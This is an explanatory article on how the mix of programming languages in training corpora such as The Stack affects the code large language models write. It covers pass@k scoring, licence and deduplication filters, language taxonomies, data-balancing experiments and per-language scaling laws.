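# How the make-up of training data affects the code that language models write in different programming languages

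## How a language model learns to write code and how its code is scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write code in many programming languages, but its quality varies by language. The models learn to program mostly from source code that programmers have published on the web, especially on GitHub, the largest host of open-source software. Most of that code is in a few languages. Raihan, Newman and Zampieri (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation*, merged seven large collections of code, removed exact duplicates and counted 646 languages. Twelve of them accounted for 74.6% of the material, including 20.2% for Python alone, while the 463 least common languages together made up 1.0%.

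In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2024) report that models usually do well in Python, JavaScript and Java but struggle in Racket and OCaml, two smaller languages with a following in universities. They attribute the gap to the amount of training data. The strength of that link depends on how a model learns and on what people count as good code.

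### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols such as a bracket. In training it repeats one exercise: guess the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Take a Python function that computes an average and stops partway through:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(
```

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Here `values` should get nearly all of the probability, because a function that has just summed a list usually goes on to count the same list. The training software then looks up the token that actually came next in the original file and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. The model learns Python through these adjustments, without being given the language's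 rules. The error on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 4.6 for 1%. The loss is the average error over a large body of text, and a lower loss is better. To write a program, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the text and code used in it are the model's corpus. Cassano and colleagues report that pretraining StarCoderBase, an open model with 15 billion parameters, took about 800 gigabytes of code and three weeks on 512 graphics processors. General-purpose models are trained on code mixed with many other kinds of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens.

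Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a comment and the first line of a function, it will usually write the rest. Asked to repair a function, it may add a second question, because a page of forum questions would continue that way. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks that software can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. Anyone with a model's parameters can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. StarCoder, for example, is StarCoderBase after two more passes through the Python portion of its training data.

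Base models give clearer evidence of how the pretraining corpus affects code, because developers can use later training to improve a model in languages where it is weak. OpenAI says it generates synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra in domains, languages and tasks where specialised data is scarce, but does not say whether this includes programming languages.

### Common and rare constructs

The same average in OCaml looks like this:

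```ocaml
let mean values =
  List.fold_left (+.) 0. values /. float_of_int (List.length values)
```

OCaml has separate operators for whole numbers and decimals, so the division sign here is `/.` where Python has `/`. Each time a construct occurs in the corpus, training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the model more likely to predict it. Python's `len(values)` and similar expressions occur in an enormous number of files, with different names and surrounding code, so the model learns to predict them in nearly any context. The operator `/.` occurs far less often, and a model trained on little OCaml may well put too much probability on the plain `/` that most popular languages share. If the model writes `/` here, the OCaml compiler, the program that checks the code and translates it for the machine, will reject the function.

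Cassano and colleagues report that The Stack, the public corpus behind StarCoderBase, contains 64 gigabytes of Python but only about 1 gigabyte of OCaml and half a gigabyte of Scheme and Racket together. They found that StarCoderBase generally scored higher in languages that made up a larger share of its training data.

The OCaml function also suggests why a model trained on little OCaml code need not fail at writing it. The function adds up the list and divides by the length, just as it would in Python, so a model that has learned this plan from Python needs only OCaml's way of writing it. Cassano and colleagues used this overlap. They had StarCoderBase translate Python functions into five languages with little public code, then tested the translations and discarded those that failed. Many did, but tens of thousands of functions passed. Transfer between languages can also cause errors, and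 the misplaced `/` would be an example.

Researchers label languages by how much code is available for training. A high-resource language is one of the few that supply most public code, such as Python, Java or JavaScript. A low-resource language is an established one with comparatively little public code, such as Racket or OCaml. A no-resource language is so new, or so private to one company, that the training data contains almost no code in it. The line between high and low is a convention. Cassano and colleagues count R, a language for statistics, as low-resource, while Raihan and colleagues put it in the medium of their four tiers, with Rust and Go. An important language can still have little public code. COBOL still runs a good deal of banking software but is in Raihan's scarcest tier, presumably because banks do not publish their programs.

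### Hidden tests and pass@1

Most measurements of code quality follow the format of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the function, which is then run on a set of hidden tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Chen and colleagues ran the code instead of comparing it with a reference solution because programmers can solve one problem in many ways. When they measured textual similarity to a reference solution, the scores for correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

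Pass@1 is the share of tasks for which the model's first attempt passes all the tests. For three of the HumanEval problems, Chen and colleagues give the chance that a single attempt by Codex, OpenAI's early code model, succeeds. It is 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple letter-shuffling cipher. On a benchmark of just these three, the expected pass@1 would be

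$$\frac{0.9 + 0.17 + 0.005}{3} \approx 0.36,$$

or 36%, a figure that describes none of the three problems well. In practice nobody knows the chances in advance, so evaluators draw *n* attempts per problem, count the *c* that pass, and average *c/n* over the problems.

The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it for each problem as

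$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the fraction is the proportion of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. At *k* = 1 the expression reduces to *c/n*. More attempts change the picture a great deal. With ten tries each, the three problems would have success chances of about 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05, and the average would rise from 36% to 63%. On the full set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, so two scores are comparable only when *k* is the same.

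Chen and colleagues also gave early evidence of how code in the training data affects a model. A general model with 12 billion parameters, the same size as Codex, solved none of the problems on a single attempt. Codex was a model from the same family, fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python.

A test-based score is too high when the tests miss errors. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a later version of the benchmark, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests to each problem and so catches many wrong programs that the original tests missed. A score can also be too high if the model trained on the answers, because it may reproduce them from memory. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand for this reason, since GitHub already holds solutions to many published exercises. Their problems have now been public for five years, so newer models may have trained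 on solutions to them. For other programming languages, researchers mostly translate the same problems and tests by machine, as in the benchmark MultiPL-E.

Passing the tests is also a narrow measure of quality. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists what it leaves out, including security vulnerabilities, maintainability, readability, efficiency and consistency of style. A function that pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command can pass every test and still let an attacker read the database. Correct Racket code can still be written in the style of Python, which is why Cassano and colleagues assessed Racket style separately. HumanEval's tasks are also single, self-contained functions, while professional programmers spend much of their time changing large codebases. The difficulty there is finding the right place among thousands of files and not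 breaking the rest.

### Prompts, cutoffs and agents

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing, so if a library's maintainers rename a function a month later, the model will still use the old name. In practice, the date is less exact. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 on its *GPT-6 Astra* model page, but reports in its training summary that it crawled the web until about May and used some data from as late as 6 August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a June cutoff for a model released on 1 September 2026.

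Users can fill gaps in what a model learned in training through the prompt. In-context learning is a model's use of material in its input, such as documentation or worked examples, without any change to its parameters. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, enough for the complete manual of a small programming language. However, patterns learned from the training corpus can still override instructions in the prompt. One HumanEval problem is to count the vowels in a word, with *y* counted as a vowel at the end of the word. Cassano and colleagues note that many models get it wrong because they are so strongly predisposed to use the familiar list of vowels.

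A coding agent is a model that can edit files, run programs and revise its work over many steps, using tools such as the command line, file-patching tool and code interpreter that OpenAI offers for GPT-6 Astra. An agent that wrote `/` in the OCaml function would run the compiler, get a message that the types do not match at that spot, and correct the line. Pass@1 does not allow this kind of correction, so it understates what an agent can do, most of all in languages whose compilers catch many mistakes and describe them precisely.

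### What the laboratories disclose

The direct way to study the effect of training data would be to compare the leading models' training corpora with their scores in each programming language, but the laboratories do not publish the necessary figures. OpenAI once disclosed more. In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that the Python training data for Codex came from 54 million GitHub repositories, and they listed the filters they had applied. OpenAI's 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra lists "source code" as one of several types of text, with no quantity or breakdown by programming language. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions software code and datasets from GitHub but gives no proportions.

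Both companies wrote these summaries because European law requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content on an official template, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Providers report size in broad bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The group has found 80 summaries and lists 46 other models that it thinks should have one. A Californian law has had a similar effect. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised, well short of details that the companies regard as competitively sensitive.

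*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on five questions about the properties of their data, such as its size and composition. The average score was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. IBM answered all five questions, so full disclosure is possible. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give the others a reason to withhold this information. None of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so the leakage problem remains unresolved for the models that people use most.

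Researchers rely on indirect evidence about the training data of commercial models. Many use open corpora such as The Stack, which excludes unlicensed code and code under copyleft licences. Copyleft licences require anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms. A commercial corpus may have a different mix. Others count public repositories, which shows how much code a laboratory could have collected but not how much it kept. The strongest evidence comes from models whose training data researchers know, either because they trained the models themselves or because the developers released the data. Cassano and colleagues chose StarCoderBase for this reason. Code Llama, from Meta, was a stronger model, but Meta had not disclosed its datasets and they could not run all their experiments on it. Open models with known training data are much smaller than commercial ones, so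 their results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size in today's coding assistants.

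## The Stack: how a public code corpus is built and which languages fill it

The Stack, the public corpus behind StarCoderBase, comes from BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and the AI platform Hugging Face. It has two versions. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the current industry standard. Commercial laboratories disclose so little about their own corpora that these two papers are the best record of how code on GitHub becomes training data. Several processing steps that seem routine greatly change the mix of languages.

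### From repositories to files

Kocetkov and colleagues used GHArchive, a public log of activity on GitHub, to list 220.9 million repositories (project folders) that were active between January 2015 and March 2022. They downloaded 62% of them. Some of the others had been deleted or made private by their owners. Only about one downloaded file in ten was unique, because programmers often copy each other's projects. The team then kept only permissively licensed files in 30 popular languages and removed near-copies.

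| Step in the first version | What remained |
|---|---|
| Repository names in the activity log | 220.9 million repositories |
| Successful downloads | 137.4 million repositories, 51.8 billion files |
| Exact copies removed | 5.3 billion files, 92.4 TB |
| 30 popular languages, any licence | 1.6 billion files, 29.6 TB |
| Permissive licences only | 317 million files, 3.1 TB |
| Near-copies removed | 195 million files, 1.45 TB |

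Lozhkov and colleagues built the second version from the September 2023 edition of the archive kept by Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that preserves source code. They extracted the latest state of the main branch of every GitHub repository in it. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) puts the complete dataset at about 67.5 TB, presumably before near-copies were removed. After that removal, 6.5 TB remained in 32 popular languages, and the training set for the largest StarCoder2 model contained 1.9 TB of it.

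### Which files the licence filter removes

The licence filter caused the largest loss in the first version, removing nine tenths of the code by volume. It mostly removed code whose owners had never chosen a licence. The detection software found no licence for 82% of repositories, while 9.6% had the MIT licence and 2.7% had Apache 2.0. The GPL family, which includes the common copyleft licences, accounted for less than 3%.

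Programmers choose permissive licenses more often in some languages than in others, so the license filter also changes the mix of languages. The figures below are in gigabytes, with the first three columns from Kocetkov and colleagues and the last two from Lozhkov and colleagues.

| Language | v1, any licence | v1, permissive | Share kept | v2, near-copies removed | v2, training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
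| Python | 738 | 191 | 26% | 233 | 192 |
| Java | 1,312 | 271 | 21% | 548 | 200 |
| JavaScript | 5,820 | 486 | 8% | 1,115 | 200 |
| C | 1,461 | 223 | 15% | 202 | 115 |
| Go | 272 | 118 | 44% | 55 | 26 |
| Rust | 79 | 40 | 51% | 16 | 12 |
| SQL | 1,439 | 18 | 1% | 281 | 36 |

The corpus had about nine gigabytes of Python for every gigabyte of Rust before the filter, and fewer than five after it. BigCode adopted the filter for legal and ethical reasons, but it also roughly doubled the amount of Rust relative to Python.

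Volume can mislead, because a few enormous files can make up most of a language's total. Kocetkov and colleagues list TypeScript among the languages with little permissive code, since only 3% of its volume passed the filter. But 26% of its files passed, more than the average of 19%. The average TypeScript file was 55 kilobytes before the filter and 7 afterwards, so the removed code included some very large files, probably generated by other programs.

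Lozhkov and colleagues changed the licence rule for the second version, keeping unlicensed files as well as permissively licensed ones. They still excluded code under commercial licences, because its owners do not intend others to use it commercially, and code under copyleft licences, because there was little of it and they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training. The second version has 15 gigabytes of Python for every gigabyte of Rust. Other things also changed between the versions, including the date and the test for near-copies, so the licence rule may not explain all of the shift.

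*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) points out that code without a licence defaults to "all rights reserved". Under the new rule, the second version therefore includes files that nobody gave permission to use, yet excludes copyleft files, whose owners did give permission on conditions.

Licence labels are also imperfect because developers copy code between projects. Under the first version's rule, a file counts as permissive if at least one repository containing it has a permissive licence, so a GPL file that someone wrongly copied into an MIT project passes. Jahanshahi and Mockus measured the problem in the second version using World of Code, a database of the history of nearly all public projects. About 15% of the 583 million files they examined appear in more than one project. For two thirds of those, the earliest project in the database is not the one that The Stack v2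 records as the source. About 2.9 million files (0.5% of the total) came from projects with restrictive licences. This estimate assumes that each file has the same licence as its project, which is not always true.

Developers can also ask BigCode to leave their code out. A search tool called "Am I in The Stack" shows them whether the corpus contains it. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced the plan on X and took requests until 20 November 2023. Ninety-one users and organisations opted out, and the team removed 22,066 of several hundred million files. Opt-outs have had practically no effect on what models learn. The low number of requests may reflect how few developers heard of the deadline more than how developers feel about being included.

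### Near-copies, generated files and language labels

Exact copies are easy to find, but much of GitHub consists of files that differ by a name or a few lines. Near-deduplication keeps one file from each such group. It treats a file as a set of pieces, in the second version runs of five words, and measures the overlap between two files *A* and *B* by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

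If two files contain 100 different pieces between them and share 80, their similarity is 0.8. Kocetkov and colleagues treated files above 0.85 as near-copies, while Lozhkov and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7. Comparing every pair among 317 million files would take about 50 million billion comparisons, so the software computes a short fingerprint for each file that tends to be similar for similar files, and compares only files that land in the same group. In the first version, removing near-copies eliminated 39% of the permissively licensed files and 54% of their volume. In the second version, the team kept the file from each group of near-copies whose repository had the most stars and forks, GitHub's measures of popularity.

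Lozhkov and colleagues next filtered for quality, removing files with very long lines, few letters or blocks of encoded data, and files marked in their opening lines as generated by a program. They kept a web page only if visible text made up at least a fifth of its code. They then cut Java from 480 GB and JavaScript from 277 GB to 200 GB each, to bring them closer to the other large languages. Later experiments test this kind of rebalancing directly. HTML, the language of web pages, fell from 2,420 GB to 99 GB. A malware scan removed 59,442 files, fewer than one in ten thousand.

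The resulting corpus contains 775 billion tokens of code in 619 languages. Seventeen widely used languages, together with documentation and configuration files, account for 525 billion of them, and the other 600 or so languages account for the remaining 250 billion. Adding GitHub discussions, notebooks, documentation, Wikipedia and scientific papers brought the training set for the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 to 913 billion tokens.

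These counts depend on how the software decides which language a file is in. The first version went by file extension, although one extension can serve several languages. For example, `.m` may mean MATLAB, Objective-C or Mathematica. The second version used a classifier based on the library GitHub uses to label code. Lozhkov and colleagues count 0.3 GB of R and no Swift in the first version, and 22 GB of R and 24 GB of Swift in the second. R grew more than seventyfold between the two versions, while Python grew less than fourfold. Unlicensed code may explain part of that, but a language as popular as Swift must have had some permissively licensed code on GitHub, so the first version's labelling must have missed a good deal of code.

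### What the filters do to a model's scores

Kocetkov and colleagues tested two of these steps by training small models, with 350 million parameters each, on four versions of the Python code. They scored the models on HumanEval and on 500 test problems from MBPP, a set of crowdsourced Python problems, and compared them with Codex and CodeGen models of similar size. OpenAI trained Codex on public GitHub code without disclosing the licences. All scores are percentages.

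| Training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any licence | 13.1 | 36.7 | 17.4 |
| Any licence, near-copies removed | 16.6 | 44.0 | 23.0 |
| Permissive only | 11.0 | 27.2 | 11.6 |
| Permissive only, near-copies removed | 13.9 | 37.0 | 15.9 |
| Codex (300 million parameters) | 13.2 | 36.3 | not reported |
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 12.8 | 35.2 | 14.1 |

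Removing near-copies helped in every comparison, even though it left much less training data. Each model processed the same number of tokens, 236 billion, so any near-copies left in the corpus took up part of that total. Earlier work cited by Kocetkov and colleagues suggests that models also use some of their capacity to memorise repeated data.

The licence filter lowered scores in every comparison. With near-copies removed, the permissive model solved 13.9% of HumanEval on a first attempt, against 16.6% for the model trained without the filter. On MBPP the scores were 15.9% and 23.0%. The HumanEval gap is only four or five problems out of 164, and removing files that contained the test questions from the training data moved scores by about one point in either direction. The MBPP gap is better evidence that the filter lowers scores, because it is wider and the benchmark has 500 problems.

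The experiment does not show whether permissive code is worse or merely scarcer. Without near-copies, the permissive Python came to 80 GB, a small part of what was available under any licence, and the team did not train a model on a random 80 GB sample of the larger set for comparison. Quantity seems the likelier cause, since an MIT licence does not make code less instructive, though the practical effect for a laboratory is the same either way.

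Even so, the permissive model roughly matched Codex and CodeGen. Kocetkov and colleagues conclude that permissive code is enough to reproduce earlier results, which holds for small models writing Python. Limiting training to permissive code could matter more for a language in which few owners add a licence, but they did not test such a language.

Later comparisons between StarCoder2 and other models involve larger models but are not controlled. Lozhkov and colleagues report that their 15-billion-parameter model, trained on permissive and unlicensed code, matched or beat the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder was better at completing code in the most common languages, but StarCoder2 matched or beat it in several smaller ones, including D, Julia, Lua and Perl. The developers of Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder did not disclose their training data, so outsiders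 cannot tell how much licensing contributed to either result. StarCoder2's training data also included the Lua functions that Cassano and colleagues had translated from Python.

### The legal dispute in 2026

Licences affect a developer's legal position only if training on code requires the owner's permission. Some lawyers and programmers argue that a model is a derivative work of its training data, so its developer must comply with every licence in that data. Others argue that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that requires no permission, which would make BigCode's licence filter legally unnecessary. If a model is a derivative work, even a permissively licensed corpus carries some legal risk, because most permissive licences require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name and copyright notice, and a model that reproduces a function usually leaves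 them out.

That omission is the subject of the best-known lawsuit over code. Programmers who had published open-source projects sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant that their complaint says learned from "all available public GitHub repositories". They gave examples in which Copilot reproduced their code almost word for word without the notices. They sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing such information from a copyrighted work. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against them. Miller (2026), writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices, rather than removing them from an existing copy.

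The ruling did not decide whether training itself is lawful. The court held that the programmers had forfeited their second theory, about the code that went into training, by not raising it properly. The appeal did not cover the two claims for breach of contract in their complaint. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), from a trade association that supported GitHub in court, concedes that AI-written code can still lead to liability, and that close similarity can be evidence that someone removed a notice.

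Outside software, the courts have not settled the fair-use question either. A federal judge in California held that Meta's training on books without consent was fair use. The 13 authors who had sued asked for leave to appeal, citing divergent rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a defunct legal research startup and stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Training on all public code therefore still carries a legal risk, which a laboratory can reduce by giving up some data and using only permissively licensed code.

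### A taxonomy of 646 languages

Raihan and colleagues merged The Stack v2 with six other collections and counted 646 languages, which they sorted into four tiers by number of tokens.

| Tier | Tokens per language | Languages | Share of all tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 billion or more | 12 | 74.6% | Python, Java, C++ |
| Medium | 10 to 100 billion | 49 | 19.0% | Go, Rust, R |
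| Low | 1 to 10 billion | 122 | 5.5% | OCaml, Racket, Julia |
| Scarce | under 1 billion | 463 | 1.0% | COBOL, Ada, Zig |

Python has the most tokens in the published figures, with 1,543 billion, or 20.2% of the total. COBOL has about 0.35 billion, or roughly one for every 4,400 tokens of Python.

The total of 7.63 trillion tokens is hard to believe. The three largest sources for which Raihan and colleagues list a token count contain 900, 960 and 250 billion, or 2.1 trillion together, even before duplicates were removed, and the other four sources are too small to supply the difference. Raihan and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the cause may lie in their appendix, where every language's token count equals its number of files multiplied by 10,000. They write that they ran every file through a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but no real measurement would give such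 a result. The Stack v2's training set averages about 1,300 tokens per file, so the published token counts are probably seven or eight times too high.

For 28 of the 32 popular languages that Lozhkov and colleagues list, the taxonomy's file count matches that of The Stack v2 alone, to the last digit they print, so the other six collections seem to have added nothing to those counts. The taxonomy also omits HTML and Markdown, a simple format for documentation, although each has more than 80 million files and would rank in the top five.

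The taxonomy appears to swap the figures for the remaining two languages, Python and Java. It lists 154 million Python files and 57 million Java files, while Lozhkov and colleagues report the reverse. Their version must be right, because the StarCoder2 training set, which they drew from the same files, contains 62 million Java files, more than the taxonomy's total. Java therefore has the 20.2% share of files and Python about 7.5%, which lowers the ratio of Python to COBOL files to about 1,600 to one.

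These errors do not change the overall picture. Twelve languages do supply about three quarters of the files on the list, and swapping Python and Java moves neither out of the top tier. The classification is still a useful rough guide if read as tiers of file counts, with boundaries at 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 files. It is not suitable for calculating precise shares or comparing languages whose files differ a lot in length.

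The 646 languages are categories of file that GitHub's software recognises, and many of them are not programming languages. CSS, which sets the appearance of web pages, is in the high tier. The medium tier includes "Public Key", a format for cryptographic keys, and WebVTT, a format for video subtitles. The smallest entries include NumPy, a Python library, with 26 files, and "Python traceback", the error report that Python prints when a program crashes, with nine. Entries like these inflate the number of scarce languages, so the finding that 72% of languages share 1% of the code partly reflects how the software defines a language.

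R is low-resource for Cassano and colleagues but in the medium tier here, and each label fits its own corpus. The taxonomy has 5.1 million R files, while the first version of The Stack, used to train StarCoderBase, had only about 40,000 after near-deduplication. A model from 2023 and a model trained on the second version could therefore have seen very different amounts of R, even with no change in how much R people write.

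### Public code and the code people use

Public code is a skewed sample of all code, even when it is counted perfectly. The Stack contains only what owners chose to publish on GitHub, and companies keep most of their programs private. COBOL, an old language used in banking, has only 34,905 files in the taxonomy. ABAP, the language of SAP's business software, has 46,774, and SAS, a statistics language common in banks and drug companies, has 69,655. LilyPond, a language for typesetting sheet music, has more than any of these, at 87,374, and the musicians who use it have little reason to keep their files private.

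Public code also over-represents work that few people ever ran. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 58% of the files in The Stack v2 had never changed after their creation. They take this as a sign of little use, because the first version of a heavily used program rarely works perfectly, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence for the link. Coursework, tutorials and abandoned experiments would fit that description. A language that many people learn but few companies publish code in would look more prominent in such a corpus than a language with the opposite pattern.

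The amount of code in a language is a poor guide to its popularity, even among languages that people publish freely. Java has 2.7 times as many files as Python in The Stack v2, although by most counts Python has more users. Java's rules encourage programmers to put each class, a basic unit of a program, in its own file, and Java code tends to be longer for the same task. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has fewer files than Vue, the file format of a single web framework. A file count misses much SQL because it is stored in databases or written inside programs in other languages.

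The corpus contains code published over many years, so older languages can outrank newer ones. Objective-C, the language for iPhone apps before Apple introduced Swift in 2014, has 11.4 million files and is in the high tier, while Swift has 7.2 million and is in the medium tier. Ruby, which was most fashionable in the 2000s, ranks above Go and Kotlin. The second version of the corpus stops in September 2023, before coding agents began to add large amounts of code to public repositories.

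## Training models on different mixes of programming languages

StarCoderBase scores better in languages that make up more of its training data, but this does not show that the amount of code is the cause. Java and Racket also differ in syntax, in how much their compilers check and in the kinds of programs people write in them. A better test keeps the model design and training method the same and changes only the mix of languages. Researchers must train a new model from scratch for each mix, so they use models far smaller than commercial ones.

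### A balanced mix of 14 languages

Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023), working mostly at Google, ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*. They collected permissively licensed code in 14 languages, removed near-copies, and trained models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters on five different mixes. One was the natural mix, which kept the languages in the proportions the team had found. Java made up 37% of it, Python and C++ about 17% each, and PHP 14%. The seven smallest languages (Dart, Lua, Rust, C#, R, Julia and Haskell) together made up less than 5%.

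The other four mixes came from Unimax, a method that divides the training budget equally among languages but limits how many times training may go over the same code. The limits were one, two, three and four passes. Suppose the budget is 100 billion tokens, the limit is three passes, and three languages have 1, 20 and 500 billion tokens of code. An equal share would be about 33 billion, but the smallest language can supply only 3 billion in three passes. The remaining 97 billion is divided equally between the other two, so training goes over the middle language about two and a half times and uses less than a tenth of the largest.

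The team also built BabelCode, software that converts a benchmark's problems and tests into all 14 languages. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@100 on HumanEval, in percent, for ten of these languages. The balanced mix is the one with a limit of three passes, which gave the best trade-off.

| Language | Share of natural mix | Score, natural mix | Score, balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|
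| Java | 36.95 | 53.4 | 49.9 |
| Python | 16.80 | 52.9 | 48.8 |
| C++ | 16.68 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| TypeScript | 4.28 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Go | 3.09 | 37.9 | 37.3 |
| Rust | 0.93 | 43.4 | 49.8 |
| C# | 0.49 | 47.9 | 44.8 |
| R | 0.11 | 16.7 | 27.9 |
| Julia | 0.03 | 27.0 | 40.0 |
| Haskell | 0.02 | 12.5 | 21.3 |

The average score rose from 32.3% to 38.6% in the seven low-resource languages and fell from 49.6% to 46.9% in the seven high-resource ones. Orlanski and colleagues highlight much larger changes, a 66% gain in low-resource languages and a 13% loss in high-resource ones. Those are relative changes averaged over all three model sizes, and the smallest models started from very low scores. For example, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 2.4% of the Haskell problems with the natural mix and 10.0% with the balanced one.

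The gain in low-resource languages shrank as the models grew, from 112% at 1 billion parameters to 68% at 2 billion and 19% at 4 billion. The loss in high-resource languages also shrank, from 15% to 9%. Model size may not be the reason, because the larger models also trained on more tokens. The largest trained on 100 billion and the smallest on 20 billion, so even with the natural mix of languages, the largest trained on five times as much Haskell.

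Still, the mix mattered a lot for the rarest languages. PaLM-Coder, a 62-billion-parameter Google model trained on less code, solved 9.0% of the Haskell problems and 12.1% of the Julia problems. The balanced model did much better in both languages with a fifteenth of the parameters.

C# scored ten points higher than Go in the table, although it had less than a sixth of Go's share of the natural mix, presumably because it resembles Java and C++, which were plentiful. All four balanced mixes included more C#, but none improved the largest model's C# score. They also included less Java, which may have cancelled any gain from the extra C#.

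In the high-resource languages, the balanced models' programs crashed or failed to compile only slightly more often. They passed fewer tests, so the models still wrote correct syntax but made more errors in logic. When the task was to translate 370 Python functions into other languages, where the logic is already given, balancing raised the largest model's scores by an average of 51% in low-resource languages and 7% in high-resource ones.

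### Scaling laws for seven languages

Two groups published papers called *Scaling Laws for Code* in late 2025. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of training data. Laboratories use such formulas to plan expensive training runs from the results of cheap ones. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code* (subtitled *Every Programming Language Matters*), fitted a separate law for each of seven languages: Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. For each language they trained models of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, on six amounts of code, from 2 to 64 billion tokens. That makes 420 runs, each on a single language. The formula is

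$$L = L_\infty + (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} + (D_c/D)^{\alpha_D}$$

*L* is the loss on code kept out of training, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constants $N_c$ and $D_c$ set the scale of the last two terms, and the exponents $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ set how fast those terms shrink as the model or the corpus grows. The first term, $L_\infty$, is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Some of it exists because nobody can predict with certainty what a programmer will name a variable.

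For a mix of all seven languages, Yang and colleagues fitted a data exponent of 0.6859. Ten times as much data then multiplies the data term by

$$10^{-0.6859} \approx 0.21.$$

If the data term starts at 0.100, ten times the data lowers it to 0.021, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.004. The first increase lowers the term by 0.079 and the second by only 0.017, so extra code helps most where there is little of it. The exponent for model size is 0.2186, so making a model ten times larger only lowers its size term to 60% of its original value. Yang and colleagues report that, in every language, adding data reduced the loss more than enlarging the model did.

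The irreducible loss was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues explain the order by how much freedom each language gives the programmer. C# has strict types and consistent naming conventions, so the next token is often obvious, while Python lets people write the same thing in many styles. Python had the largest exponents, so it gained most from extra data and larger models. Rust's exponents were noticeably smaller.

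The estimated irreducible loss depends on the formula used. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime*, trained 117 models on mixed code and fitted two formulas to the results. The formula above gave an irreducible loss of 0.22. In the other, Farseer, the benefit of extra data depends on model size. Farseer fitted better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%, and its irreducible loss is zero. Yang and colleagues' order of languages may well hold for models of the sizes they trained, but their values for $L_\infty$ are extrapolations.

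### Low loss and working programs

Models reach low loss on C# and Java, but they don't write their best code in those languages. Yang and colleagues also trained models on all seven languages together and tested them on MultiPL-E, the machine-translated version of HumanEval. The table lists the five languages they give scores for, from lowest to highest irreducible loss.

| Language | Pass@1, 0.5 billion parameters | Pass@1, 7 billion parameters |
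|---|---|---|
| C# | 10.1% | 37.3% |
| Java | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| TypeScript | 15.7% | 40.3% |
| JavaScript | 7.5% | 36.0% |
| Python | 14.0% | 34.2% |

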